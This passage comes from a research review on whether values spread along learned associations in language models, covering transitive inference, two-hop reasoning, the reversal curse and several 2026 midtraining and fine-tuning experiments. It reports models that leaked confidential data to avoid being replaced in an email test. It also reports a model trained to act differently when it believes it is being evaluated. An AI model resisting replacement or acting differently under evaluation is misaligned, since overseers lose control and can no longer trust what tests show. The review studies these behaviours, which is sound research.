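B's loss counts for less than its win because the learner already expects A to beat B. The final scores are also a least-squares solution, meaning they minimize the squared errors. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) apply this standard statistical method to the task that researchers commonly give to people and animals.

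This differs from a chain of value in two ways. First, an item gains nothing from appearing beside a high-ranking one, and B's score falls each time it loses to A. Second, distance makes two items easier to tell apart, whereas each extra link in a chain of value weakens the response. The scores of A and E differ by 4, while those of neighbours differ by only 1. People also find distant pairs easier to judge than close ones. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* replicates this pattern, which is called the *symbolic distance effect*.

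A language model trained on comparisons between cheeses that are adjacent in a ranking could therefore learn to rank them all without value spreading from one cheese to another. Its preferences for pairs it wasn't trained on would not be evidence that value can spread from the cheeses to a political opinion.

Animals and people may not rely only on a separate value for each item. Ciranka and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations*, describe one account in which learners hold such values and another in which they draw on explicit memories of the pairs. Recordings of brain cells whose firing rate reflects an item's rank, summarised in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, support the first account. However, *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that a purely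 associative model could not explain some hens' choices.

Simple scores have more trouble when two lists are joined. Suppose a learner scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1, scores a separate list of D, E and F the same way, and then learns only that C ranks above D. To bring that difference to 1, it raises C to 0.5 and lowers D to −0.5. C now outranks B, which contradicts the first list, and B ties with E, which it should outrank. Yet people and animals can quickly merge two lists after learning the pair that connects them, according to *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*. They must somehow revise how they rank items that were absent from the new comparison, so linking lists resembles propagation more closely than ordinary transitive inference does.

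### Why simple networks learn a ranking, and how an exception can break it

A learner could instead memorise each training pair separately, but it would then have no basis for ranking B against D. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) worked out when simple learners acquire a ranking. Cheng and Lippl (2026) extended the analysis to orders that contain an exception in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*.

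Their model of a simple network gives this output for the comparison of items j and k:

f(j, k) = r(j) − r(k) + t(j, k)

Here r is the score of an item and t is a correction that applies only to the pair being compared. A positive output means j ranks higher. For a pair that never appeared in training, t is zero, so the output is the difference between the two scores, which is always transitive.

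How much the network relies on corrections depends on a quantity called the *conjunctivity factor*:

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d)/(κₛ − κ_d)

The κ values measure how similarly the network responds internally to two comparisons. κₛ is for identical comparisons, κₒ for comparisons that share one item in the same position, and κ_d for comparisons that share no items. When κₛ is 1 and κ_d is 0, a κₒ of 0.5 gives an α of 0, which means the network represents the two items in a comparison separately and can only rank them. A κₒ of 0 gives an α of 1, which means the network represents every pair as unrelated to every other and can only memorise. In networks with one hidden layer, α is typically between 0 and 0.3.

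Among the solutions that fit the training pairs, the model picks the one with the smallest weights, which means minimising

cost = [2/(1 − α)] × Σr² + (1/α) × Σt²

With α at 0.15, the multiplier is about 2.4 for squared scores and 6.7 for squared corrections, which favors using scores wherever they work. If there are no exceptions, the network ranks every untrained pair correctly for any α below 1.

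Now suppose that nine items stand in order but item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors, and no set of scores can fit a loop. The network needs corrections, and there are two extreme ways to combine them with scores. It can make the corrections as small as possible, or it can make the scores as small as possible:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
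|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Smallest scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The solution with the smallest corrections correctly ranks item 3 above item 7, while the one with the smallest scores reverses them, although neither item belongs to the loop. The trained network falls between these two solutions. It is closer to the second when α is large, because corrections then require smaller weights, or when training penalises large weights more heavily. Longer ordered lists on either side of the loop also make the mistake more likely, while lengthening the loop has much less effect.

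Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 4 billion weights on invented orders of sports teams and on poker hands. Without an exception, the models ranked untrained pairs correctly. With an exception, accuracy stayed above chance for comparisons within one side of the loop but varied widely for comparisons across it, which some models got wrong more than half the time. When they trained only the final layer and increased the penalty on changing its weights, accuracy on comparing items 3 and 7 eventually fell below chance, as the theory predicts.

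The models did better with the true order of poker hands than with the reverse, so prior knowledge helped a new ranking to generalise. Low-rank adapters generally did worse than full fine-tuning, which suggests that experiments with adapters may underestimate this kind of generalisation.

### Whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately

A *two-hop question*, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", can be answered by combining two facts, which in this case are linked by John Lennon. Models do better on such questions when they first write out the intermediate step, a method called *chain-of-thought*. Answers given without this step are the closer parallel to value spreading along a chain, because value would spread through stored links without the model writing them out.

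In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 sets of facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts from every set, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 sets, they also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 sets.

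The models recalled the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, they performed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken from another question, so they found no sign of even a partial connection between the facts.

The result changed with the source of the facts:

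| Facts | How the model got them | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented | Separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented | The same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented | Both in the prompt, among distractors | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from pretraining | Fine-tuning on the invented fact only | About 20% correct |

A model's success at combining two facts from the same training document is weak evidence that it reasoned from one fact to the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to connect them directly.

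The last condition is more informative. In one example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, roughly three times as many as it did.

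Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because it stored the two invented facts in the wrong layers. A network processes text layer by layer, so it must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. The researchers forced the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later ones, but this did not help. Poor placement would not have explained a complete failure, since about half the pairs of facts should be stored in the right order by chance.

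### Why recalling a fact differs from using it

Fine-tuning may teach a model to say the middle term without giving it a form that later steps can use. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models new facts, such as that a person had become a citizen of Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could name the new country but usually got the two-hop question wrong. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they gave the middle term, such as "Japan", as the answer.

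Shi compared the models' activations at the phrase describing the country with the original model's activations for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning had not brought the two closer together in the layers where the model looks up the second fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations in one of those layers with the original model's activations for the new country raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21–28% depending on the training method. The models could therefore look up the second fact once they had a usable representation of the country.

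To build this into training, Shi added the following term to the loss:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's activation when it processes the name of the new country. A further term kept the model's activations for other people unchanged. Without using any two-hop examples, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49% on the benchmark that combines an invented fact with a known one, compared with 67% when the question included the middle term. The method needs a middle term that the model has already learned, so this result doesn't show that two entirely invented facts would combine.

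In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts and some two-hop questions, which combine two facts. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second step in other training questions. If that fact had only appeared on its own, the network failed no matter how long it trained.

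Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network's layers divide the work. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a second fact, which they haven't learned to do for facts that appeared alone in training. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers, and running the network twice, let it answer every type of question.

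Running a network twice isn't always enough for it to link two facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard network and two repeating designs could answer almost none of the questions whose middle term was missing from the two-hop training examples. Two versions of a new design, which passes the middle term to the second run as if it were an input word, answered these questions almost perfectly when training targeted only the answers. When training covered every token, as it does in pretraining, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the network still recalled both facts.

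Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference. Models might be able to combine a fact from pretraining with an invented one because the pretraining fact has probably appeared as a step in many kinds of sentence.

Ordinary pretraining at modest scale does not guarantee the skill. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time. The best 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text accompanied the facts.

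Larger and more recent models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on combinations of facts they already knew, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Gemini's prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the question, and without the count it scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores. The failure with two invented facts, found in models from 2024, may not apply to models this capable.

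### Links that work in only one direction

A model may also be able to use a learned fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. When given the description first, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

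The reversal curse comes mainly from word order. A standard model learns to predict the next token, so a sentence that starts with the name trains it to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. On one version of the task, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) noted that even trillions of training tokens don't fix the problem, because many facts are rare. They reduced it by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact.

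By 2026 researchers understood reversal failures well and could largely prevent them. In a controlled experiment, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) ruled out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause, and found that training on both word orders made accuracy almost equal in the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined training objectives that prevent these failures and found signs that models still store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

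The wording of the documents therefore matters for a chain of value. If every document mentions a cheese first and a political value second, the trained model may learn to infer the political value from the cheese but not the reverse. Honey and Dwyer's model of animal learning, in which events that occur together become linked in both directions, would describe this one-way learning poorly.

### Out-of-context reasoning

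Models sometimes draw conclusions that no training document states. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, call this *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model deduces an implication of a new fact by connecting it with other things it has learned. If a model is fine-tuned on examples of several people who live in Paris and speak French, and then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, it will tend to conclude that Raul speaks French. If the other Parisians write code in Java, it will tend to conclude that Raul does too.

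Huang and colleagues compared valid and spurious conclusions by pairing five facts with five implications and assigning each pair to a group of fictional people. The training data gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20% of each group. For the remaining people, they ranked ten candidate answers by probability, with 0 as the best rank. A model that could only identify answers of the right type would average 2.

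| Link | Range of mean ranks across five models |
|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00–0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19–4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15–3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82–1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17–1.28 |

All five models learned the true link almost perfectly. For the four arbitrary links, 17 of the 20 results were better than 2, some only slightly. Models can therefore extend an arbitrary link to new people, but less reliably than a link that agrees with what they already know. As few as four examples per group were enough.

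The theory explains why a network would do this at all. In a very simple network, a table W holds a number for each combination of person and answer. Suppose Anna appears in training with both her city and her language, and Raul only with his city:

| | Anna | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The training data does not determine x. Huang and colleagues prove that if the network stores W as a single matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Here that sum is 3 + x², so x stays at 0 and the network does not infer Raul's language.

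Real transformers store this table as the product of two matrices. Training then favours a small *nuclear norm*, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns can reproduce the whole table. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is √(x² − 2x + 5), which falls from about 2.24 when x is 0 to 2 when x is 1. The network fills in the missing entry because giving Raul the same pattern as Anna lowers the norm.

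In the full (product) model, the correct implication scores higher than any wrong answer by at least √(m₁/m₂) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here m₁ is the number of people in each group with both facts in training, and m₂ is the number with only the first. If 20% of a group have both facts and 80% have only the first, the margin is at least 0.5. In the single-matrix model, the margin over other implications is exactly 0. In a test with 80 people, both models fitted the training data, but only the product model predicted the missing implications.

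The formula does not depend on whether the link is causal, so the same mechanism produces both the valid conclusion and the spurious one. The proof covers only a one-layer network, but the experiments with full language models agree with its main prediction.

### What this suggests about values

Together, these experiments suggest that a new value should spread more readily through links a model has had since pretraining than through links it has just been taught. Models could combine an invented fact with a known one but not with another invented one, and they generalised better when poker hands or languages matched what they already knew. This is an inference, because the experiments tested facts and rankings and did not measure the spread of a value.

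Findings about how models link facts may not apply to values. To answer a two-hop question, a model must produce one particular name, whereas a value could spread by making a choice slightly more likely. A link too weak to produce the right answer might therefore still change a preference.

How an experimenter teaches a new link may matter as much as the link's age. Documents describing many people who like a certain cheese and hold a certain political view would resemble Huang and colleagues' training data, where arbitrary links did spread. Separate statements that A goes with X and that X is good would be more like the two invented facts that models failed to combine. If value didn't spread along links taught the second way, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether it spreads along the links between foods, places and political parties that a model has learned from trillions of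 tokens.

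## Experiments that give a language model two links and test the ends

Four experiments from 2026 come closer to testing a chain of value than the studies of facts and rankings do. In each, researchers trained a language model on one thing and tested its response to another thing linked to the first. The link came from documents written for the experiment, from ordinary pretraining, from words that people associate with each other, or from using a preferred word in code.

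### Cheeses with a reason attached

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different reasons for the same preferences. They wrote two *model specs*, which are documents that describe how a developer wants a model to behave. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one attributed them to support for America and the other to a concern for affordability.

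Both copies started as Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers midtrained each copy on documents about one of the specs, which linked the cheeses to a broader value, either affordability or America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences and were consistent with either value. Finally, they tested the copies on subjects the chats didn't cover. The affordability tests included choices in art, transport and fashion, and the America tests covered political opinions on economic and cultural questions.

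Each copy moved towards the value in its own spec. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items, and the America copy took more pro-American positions. Both copies trained on the same cheese chats, so the chats alone can't explain this difference.

The documents alone might have produced the tied value, so Li and colleagues also tested models that were trained on the documents but received only general instruction training, without any cheese preferences. On average across four training runs, these models showed the tied value less often than models that had gone through both stages. The cheese training therefore added to the documents' effect in this experiment.

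The order of training matches sensory preconditioning, with the broader value as A and the cheeses as X. But in sensory preconditioning, A and X are both neutral when the learner first links them, whereas these documents are not neutral about America. They describe an assistant called Llama that judges cheeses by whether they represent American identity, and 1,400 of the 6,400 documents in the America set concern its "core nationalistic philosophy". The model is therefore trained on many statements that Llama favours America before it is trained to prefer any cheese.

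The documents also state a reason, whereas a rat learns only that two events occur together. This allows a rival explanation in which no value passes from the cheeses to politics. Fine-tuning teaches the model to talk like the Llama in the documents, at least about cheese, and the model may then adopt the rest of Llama's character. If so, training on any other habit the documents gave Llama, such as a way of formatting lists, should increase the model's support for America just as much.

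### Whether the cheese training was necessary

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, reconstructing the parts of the data and scoring code that were not public. They trained each model with the America documents, the affordability documents or neither, and with or without the cheese chats. This let them separate any effect the documents have on a value by themselves from any effect they have on what the model learns from the cheese chats, and only the second effect would suggest a chain.

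To measure the second effect, they calculated an *interaction*, which is the effect of the cheese chats on a model that has read the documents, minus their effect on a model that hasn't:

interaction = [T(documents and cheese) − T(documents only)] − [T(cheese only) − T(neither)]

Here T is the score for the broader value. Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither kind of training, 0.60 with the documents only and 0.45 with the cheese chats only. If the two effects add up, a model with both kinds of training should score 0.65, and the interaction is 0. A score of 0.80 would give an interaction of 0.15, which neither stage could produce alone.

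| Model | Interaction for affordability (95% interval) | Interaction for America (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
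| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

The average interaction is about 0.05 for affordability and 0.06 for America, but the results vary widely between models. Llama has the largest interaction for America and none for affordability, while Nemo shows the reverse. If value generally passed from cheeses to whatever the documents linked them to, the same model should have shown both effects. Baines and colleagues trained each model once per condition, so some of this variation may come from chance differences between runs.

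The interaction can be positive even when the cheese training lowers the value. OLMo was less pro-American after the America documents and the cheese chats than after the documents alone. Its interaction is positive because the chats lowered the score more in the model that was not trained on the documents. The documents may have limited the decline in the pro-American value, which is different from value spreading to it.

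Baines and colleagues conclude that they have strong evidence for the documents' direct effect but only weak evidence that the cheese training draws on the documents. That seems right for the cheeses, but the Llama result for America still deserves attention because it agrees with the original experiment and its interval is far from zero.

### From preferences to conduct

Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they tested how models behaved. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, for example, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They midtrained models on documents about the spec, then trained them on short conversations that followed it. In the test, the models were in charge of a company's email and discovered that they might be replaced. They could prevent this by causing harm, such as by leaking confidential data.

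Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases before this training and 5% afterwards. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7%. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone also left the rates well above those from the combined training.

The two stages therefore worked together here, but the tested behavior was much more closely related to the training than politics is to cheese. The documents explained why an AI system should not put its own survival above everything else, and the test measured whether the model did.

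To test what the reasons contributed, Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful conduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reasoning was 20% with the basic rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

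When Baines and colleagues repeated the email test with Qwen2.5, contrary examples making up 2% of the fine-tuning data raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate with the same contrary examples was 65%. The documents therefore reduced the effect of the contrary examples but did not prevent it. In a related setting, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after reasoning training.

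*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design to limit what spreads. Midtraining documents first teach Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super that AI systems behave unsafely when an invented "quarantine" marker is present and normally otherwise. Fine-tuning then pairs the marker with risky advice in a distinctive style. The aim is for the style to spread to ordinary conversations while the risky conduct stays tied to the marker. Baines and colleagues report that midtraining could shape which properties spread, but that the outcome was sensitive to the details of training.

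### Do random cheese preferences work as well?

If a model's support for America comes from liking American cheeses, training on random cheese preferences should have less effect on that support. *MSM preference-AFT LoRAs*, a set of adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes this comparison, but its results describe the adapters' weights, not the models' answers.

Each adapter has rank 1 and changes only one part of layer 7, so for any input it can only add a multiple of a single direction to the activations there. The release includes the *cosine* between this direction and several others, which is 1 for directions that match, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. The most relevant column gives the cosine with an "America component", which is a reference direction for the model midtrained on the America documents minus one for the original model.

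| Preferences in the fine-tuning data | Cosine in the America-midtrained model | Cosine in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Full cheese set | 0.308 | −0.351 |
| Random cheese preferences | 0.301 | −0.320 |
| Liked cheeses only | 0.227 | −0.184 |
| Liked "ball" items | 0.138 | −0.115 |
| Liked "nonball" items | 0.147 | −0.107 |

Geometry alone can produce most of the pattern in which fine-tuning seems to move the midtrained model towards America and the original model away from it. The release's other columns suggest that the two reference directions have a cosine of about 0.73. If they are also equally long, an adapter that exactly reproduced the midtrained model's reference direction would score √((1 − 0.73)/2), or about 0.37, and one that exactly reproduced the original model's would score −0.37. These scores would be the same whether or not the difference between the two directions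 had anything to do with America.

Comparing sets of preferences within the midtrained model is fairer. In that model, random cheese preferences score almost exactly as high as the full set, and both score about twice as high as preferences for other items. The measure therefore seems to depend on whether the preferences are about cheese, and hardly at all on which cheeses the model likes. Only a test of the model's opinions could show whether random preferences also make it more pro-American.

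### Giving traits to Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to one of the company's commercial models in June 2026. The team wrote a list of desirable traits and used it to produce two kinds of training data, midtraining documents and chats. The documents included forum threads, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already had the traits. The chats showed an assistant acting on those traits.

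Both kinds of data taught the traits directly, so this did not test a chain. It did show that a model can learn a description of itself without reliably acting on it. The early midtrained versions could name the traits when asked about important values, but they did not reliably show them in conversation. Midtraining improved the ability to name the traits much more than the chats did.

Four tests measured how the model behaved in situations unlike the training chats. In one, it played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to provoke it into violating a trait. Chat training improved results on all four tests, with mild to significant gains. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of chat training. It worked only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's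 abilities.

Some habits spread from the chats unintentionally. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and it learned to ask even about "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask every time. This spread requires no link between two values, because the model just did not learn when asking was appropriate.

The team also suspected that the many chats that opened by validating the user's feelings encouraged the model to accept delusions. To test this link, they removed those chats and retrained the model. Emotionally validating openings fell from 26% of replies to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. This is only weak evidence against the link, since the change in openings was small.

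### Favourite teams and political opinions

Terry relied on links that a model should already have learned in pretraining, between a team and its region and between that region and its politics. Terry trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on examples that each paired a question about its favourite sports team with only a team's name as the answer. The Southern set had 99 examples and the coastal set had 98. Both included professional and college teams, and a college could appear several times, once for each sport.

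Terry chose nine questions in advance, covering gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, the US immigration enforcement agency, welfare spending, climate change and the two main parties. The models answered on a scale from 0 to 9, and Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers. The controls for each trained model were the original model and the other trained model.

The coastal and Southern models both became more supportive of gun rights, which is usually a conservative position, and of abortion, which is usually a liberal one. The predicted split, with the coastal model liberal and the Southern one conservative, did not appear.

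Weak links could explain why the two models did not differ, since an association weakens quickly along a chain of modest links. But if the links were weak, neither model should have changed much politically, and both changed considerably. The contrast between the sets may also have been weak, since a state such as Florida is both coastal and Southern.

Part of that change came from the models becoming less coherent. Terry took some of the models' most extreme ratings and asked 50 times for an explanation of each. The Southern model sometimes defended its rating of 1 for gay marriage, but it also replied "My response should have been a 9" and "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal model was even less coherent. The original model almost always justified its ratings.

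Random answers alone would not produce the whole pattern, because they would pull extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale and leave a rating of 5 about the same on average. But in both models, the rating for the immigration enforcement agency often fell from 5 to 0.

That change fits the idea that the models had learned to give opinions. The original model often explained its ratings by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, so a 5 may have been a neutral answer. Training it to name favourites could have removed this tendency. But learning to give opinions does not explain the occasional low ratings for gay marriage. The two explanations together explain the results better than either does alone.

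An experimenter could test whether the changes in political answers depend on the sports teams by training another copy of the model to name favourite colours. If that copy's political answers changed in the same way, the sports teams would have contributed nothing. Terry's results also don't rule out a small regional effect, because nine questions and one trained copy per region could easily have missed it.

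### Word associations and cultural values

In *ALIGN*, Liu, Shrestha and Huang (2026) compared the words that people connect with "red". Americans offered danger, stop and anger, while Chinese respondents offered happiness, celebration and luck. The researchers asked whether training a model on such associations would also change its answers to questions about values.

Their Mandarin data contained 2 million responses from 40,000 people to about 10,000 words. For English, they used the American participants' responses from a similar collection. They trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to list the associations for a word. In reinforcement learning, it received the associations in random order and was rewarded for ranking them by how often people had produced them.

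The test used 221 questions from the World Values Survey, which records attitudes across many countries. For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. Their distance measure is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they do not overlap:

| Model and survey | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
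|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese survey | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 |
| Qwen, Chinese survey | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 |
| Llama, American survey | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 |
| Qwen, American survey | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 |

The researchers also selected the 50 questions on which Americans and Chinese people disagreed most. After supervised fine-tuning on Chinese associations, the number of answers closer to those of the Chinese respondents rose from 13 to 25 for Qwen and from 20 to 24 for Llama. When asked to choose between freedom and equality, Qwen gave freedom a probability of 83% before training and 33% afterwards. In the survey, 77% of Americans and 34% of Chinese respondents chose freedom.

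This experiment differs from conditioning because the researchers taught the model only links between words and never rewarded it for favouring an item. If value spread along a chain of links, the new links must have connected to attitudes that the model already held or knew about.

The size of the changes doesn't fit a simple chain of this kind. Llama learned the American associations well, and the share of its first five words that matched people's rose from 75% to 88%, but its survey answers moved away from those of Americans. With the Chinese associations, both models reached 69%. Llama had improved much more than Qwen, but Qwen's survey answers changed more on the 50 selected questions. Reinforcement learning brought Llama's answers much closer to the Chinese survey, although its correlation with people's rankings of Chinese associations rose only from 0.211 to 0.226.

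The distance measure could explain some of the improvement. Llama often gave one answer a probability above 90%, whereas people's answers were more evenly divided. Any training that made Llama less certain could therefore bring it closer to both populations. For example, the probability it gave to the answer that ordinary people never have to pay a bribe fell from 93% to 77%, which is closer to the survey shares of 28% in America and 4% in China. Greater uncertainty can't explain why Qwen's answer about freedom reversed.

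The Chinese associations were in Mandarin, so the main rival explanation is that training on any Mandarin text might make a model answer more like the Chinese writers whose work it read in pretraining. This would fit the larger change in Qwen, which handled Chinese better than Llama from the start. The Chinese survey was also in Mandarin, but the researchers gave it to the original models in Mandarin too, so the language of the questions can't by itself explain the change.

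Two controls would help separate the effects of culture and language. An experimenter could train one model on Mandarin words with shuffled associations, which would keep the language and remove the cultural links. The experimenter could train a second model on the Chinese associations translated into English, then survey it in English. If only the second model's answers moved towards the Chinese answers, the associations would be responsible.

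### Preferred words and confidence

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a value signal inside Qwen3-8B. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean how likely the current course of action is to succeed. This corresponds to a model's confidence in what it is doing, not to how much it likes something.

To find the signal, the researchers created 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden condition, such as including a dash. The user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant works out the condition, and from then on it succeeds on the first attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph written after this discovery, averaged the activations that followed the required feature, and subtracted the average of those that came before it. The resulting direction separates text written after a success from text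 written before it. It also worked for 25 conditions that were not used to construct it.

Adding this direction to the activations made the model reconsider less often on competition mathematics problems, and subtracting it made the model reconsider more often. Adding it also made the model write code with fewer comments.

Jiang and colleagues then used DPO to train 50 copies, each to choose a different item, such as "accordion", over several others. On average, the copies chose their item 27% of the time before training and 88% after. The researchers measured the signal as the assistant gave each possible answer. Before training, the signal was highest for the copy's item in 21% of trials, close to chance. After training, this share was 36.2%, and it had risen in 44 of the 50 copies.

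The increase also appeared when the researchers placed the preferred word in ordinary sentences. There, it was about 25 times as large as the increase for words the copy had not learned to prefer, so drift that affects all words equally cannot explain it.

The researchers asked 20 of the trained copies to solve 225 programming problems and use a particular word when naming parts of the code. When the copies used their preferred word, they wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects). Control words made little difference. In copies that had learned to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect.

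### Why the signal is not desire

The signal rose only once the assistant had given the preferred word in its own answer. In a test with ten copies, the share of trials in which the signal was highest for that word rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word was in the assistant's answer, but barely changed, from 19.3% to 20.2%, when it was in the user's list of options. If the signal measured how attractive a word is, it should have risen in both places.

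Jiang and colleagues also added the direction to an option in the user's list, but the original model didn't choose that option more often. Adding a different direction raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They had built this one by comparing paragraphs written before and after the user's first approval, and after DPO the value along it rose for the preferred word in both positions. It may be closer to a measure of how good something seems.

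As further evidence, the copies chose their preferred word 88% of the time, but the signal was highest for that word in only about a third of trials. Something other than this signal must account for most of their choices.

The coding result is not a complete chain either, because the code contains the preferred word, the trained item, when the researchers measure the comments. To show that confidence passed to programming through a link, they would have to remove the word and find that the code still changed.

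The shorter code also has a simpler possible explanation. In the selection task, the correct reply is just the name of the item, so training may have connected the preferred word with brief answers. Training to avoid a word would discourage brief answers that contain it, which would explain the opposite effect. An experimenter could check by removing the confidence direction while the model writes code. If the comments did not return, confidence would not be why they disappeared.

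Another result in the same paper looks more like a chain. Other researchers had trained a larger model on documents that described an invented company, Wood Labs, as an evaluator of AI systems, and had also trained it to write type hints when it believed it was being evaluated. Jiang and colleagues found that a prompt that mentioned Wood Labs, but not evaluation, raised the confidence signal by about 0.7 standard deviations in one layer compared with an ordinary prompt. The original model showed almost no difference. If the type-hint training never mentioned Wood Labs, this could be a chain from the company to evaluation and from evaluation to the rewarded habit of writing type hints.

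### Which links carried value

| Experiment | Link between the trained item and the test | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheeses | Documents that state a reason | The tied value rose in the original experiment but inconsistently in the replication | The documents had already taught the value |
| Sports teams | Region and politics, known from pretraining | No regional difference | The regional links were too weak to show |
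| Word associations | Words that people in one culture connect | Answers moved towards that culture, most clearly in Qwen | Training in the culture's language |
| Preferred words | The word appears in the code | Higher confidence signal and fewer comments | The word had become a cue for brief answers |

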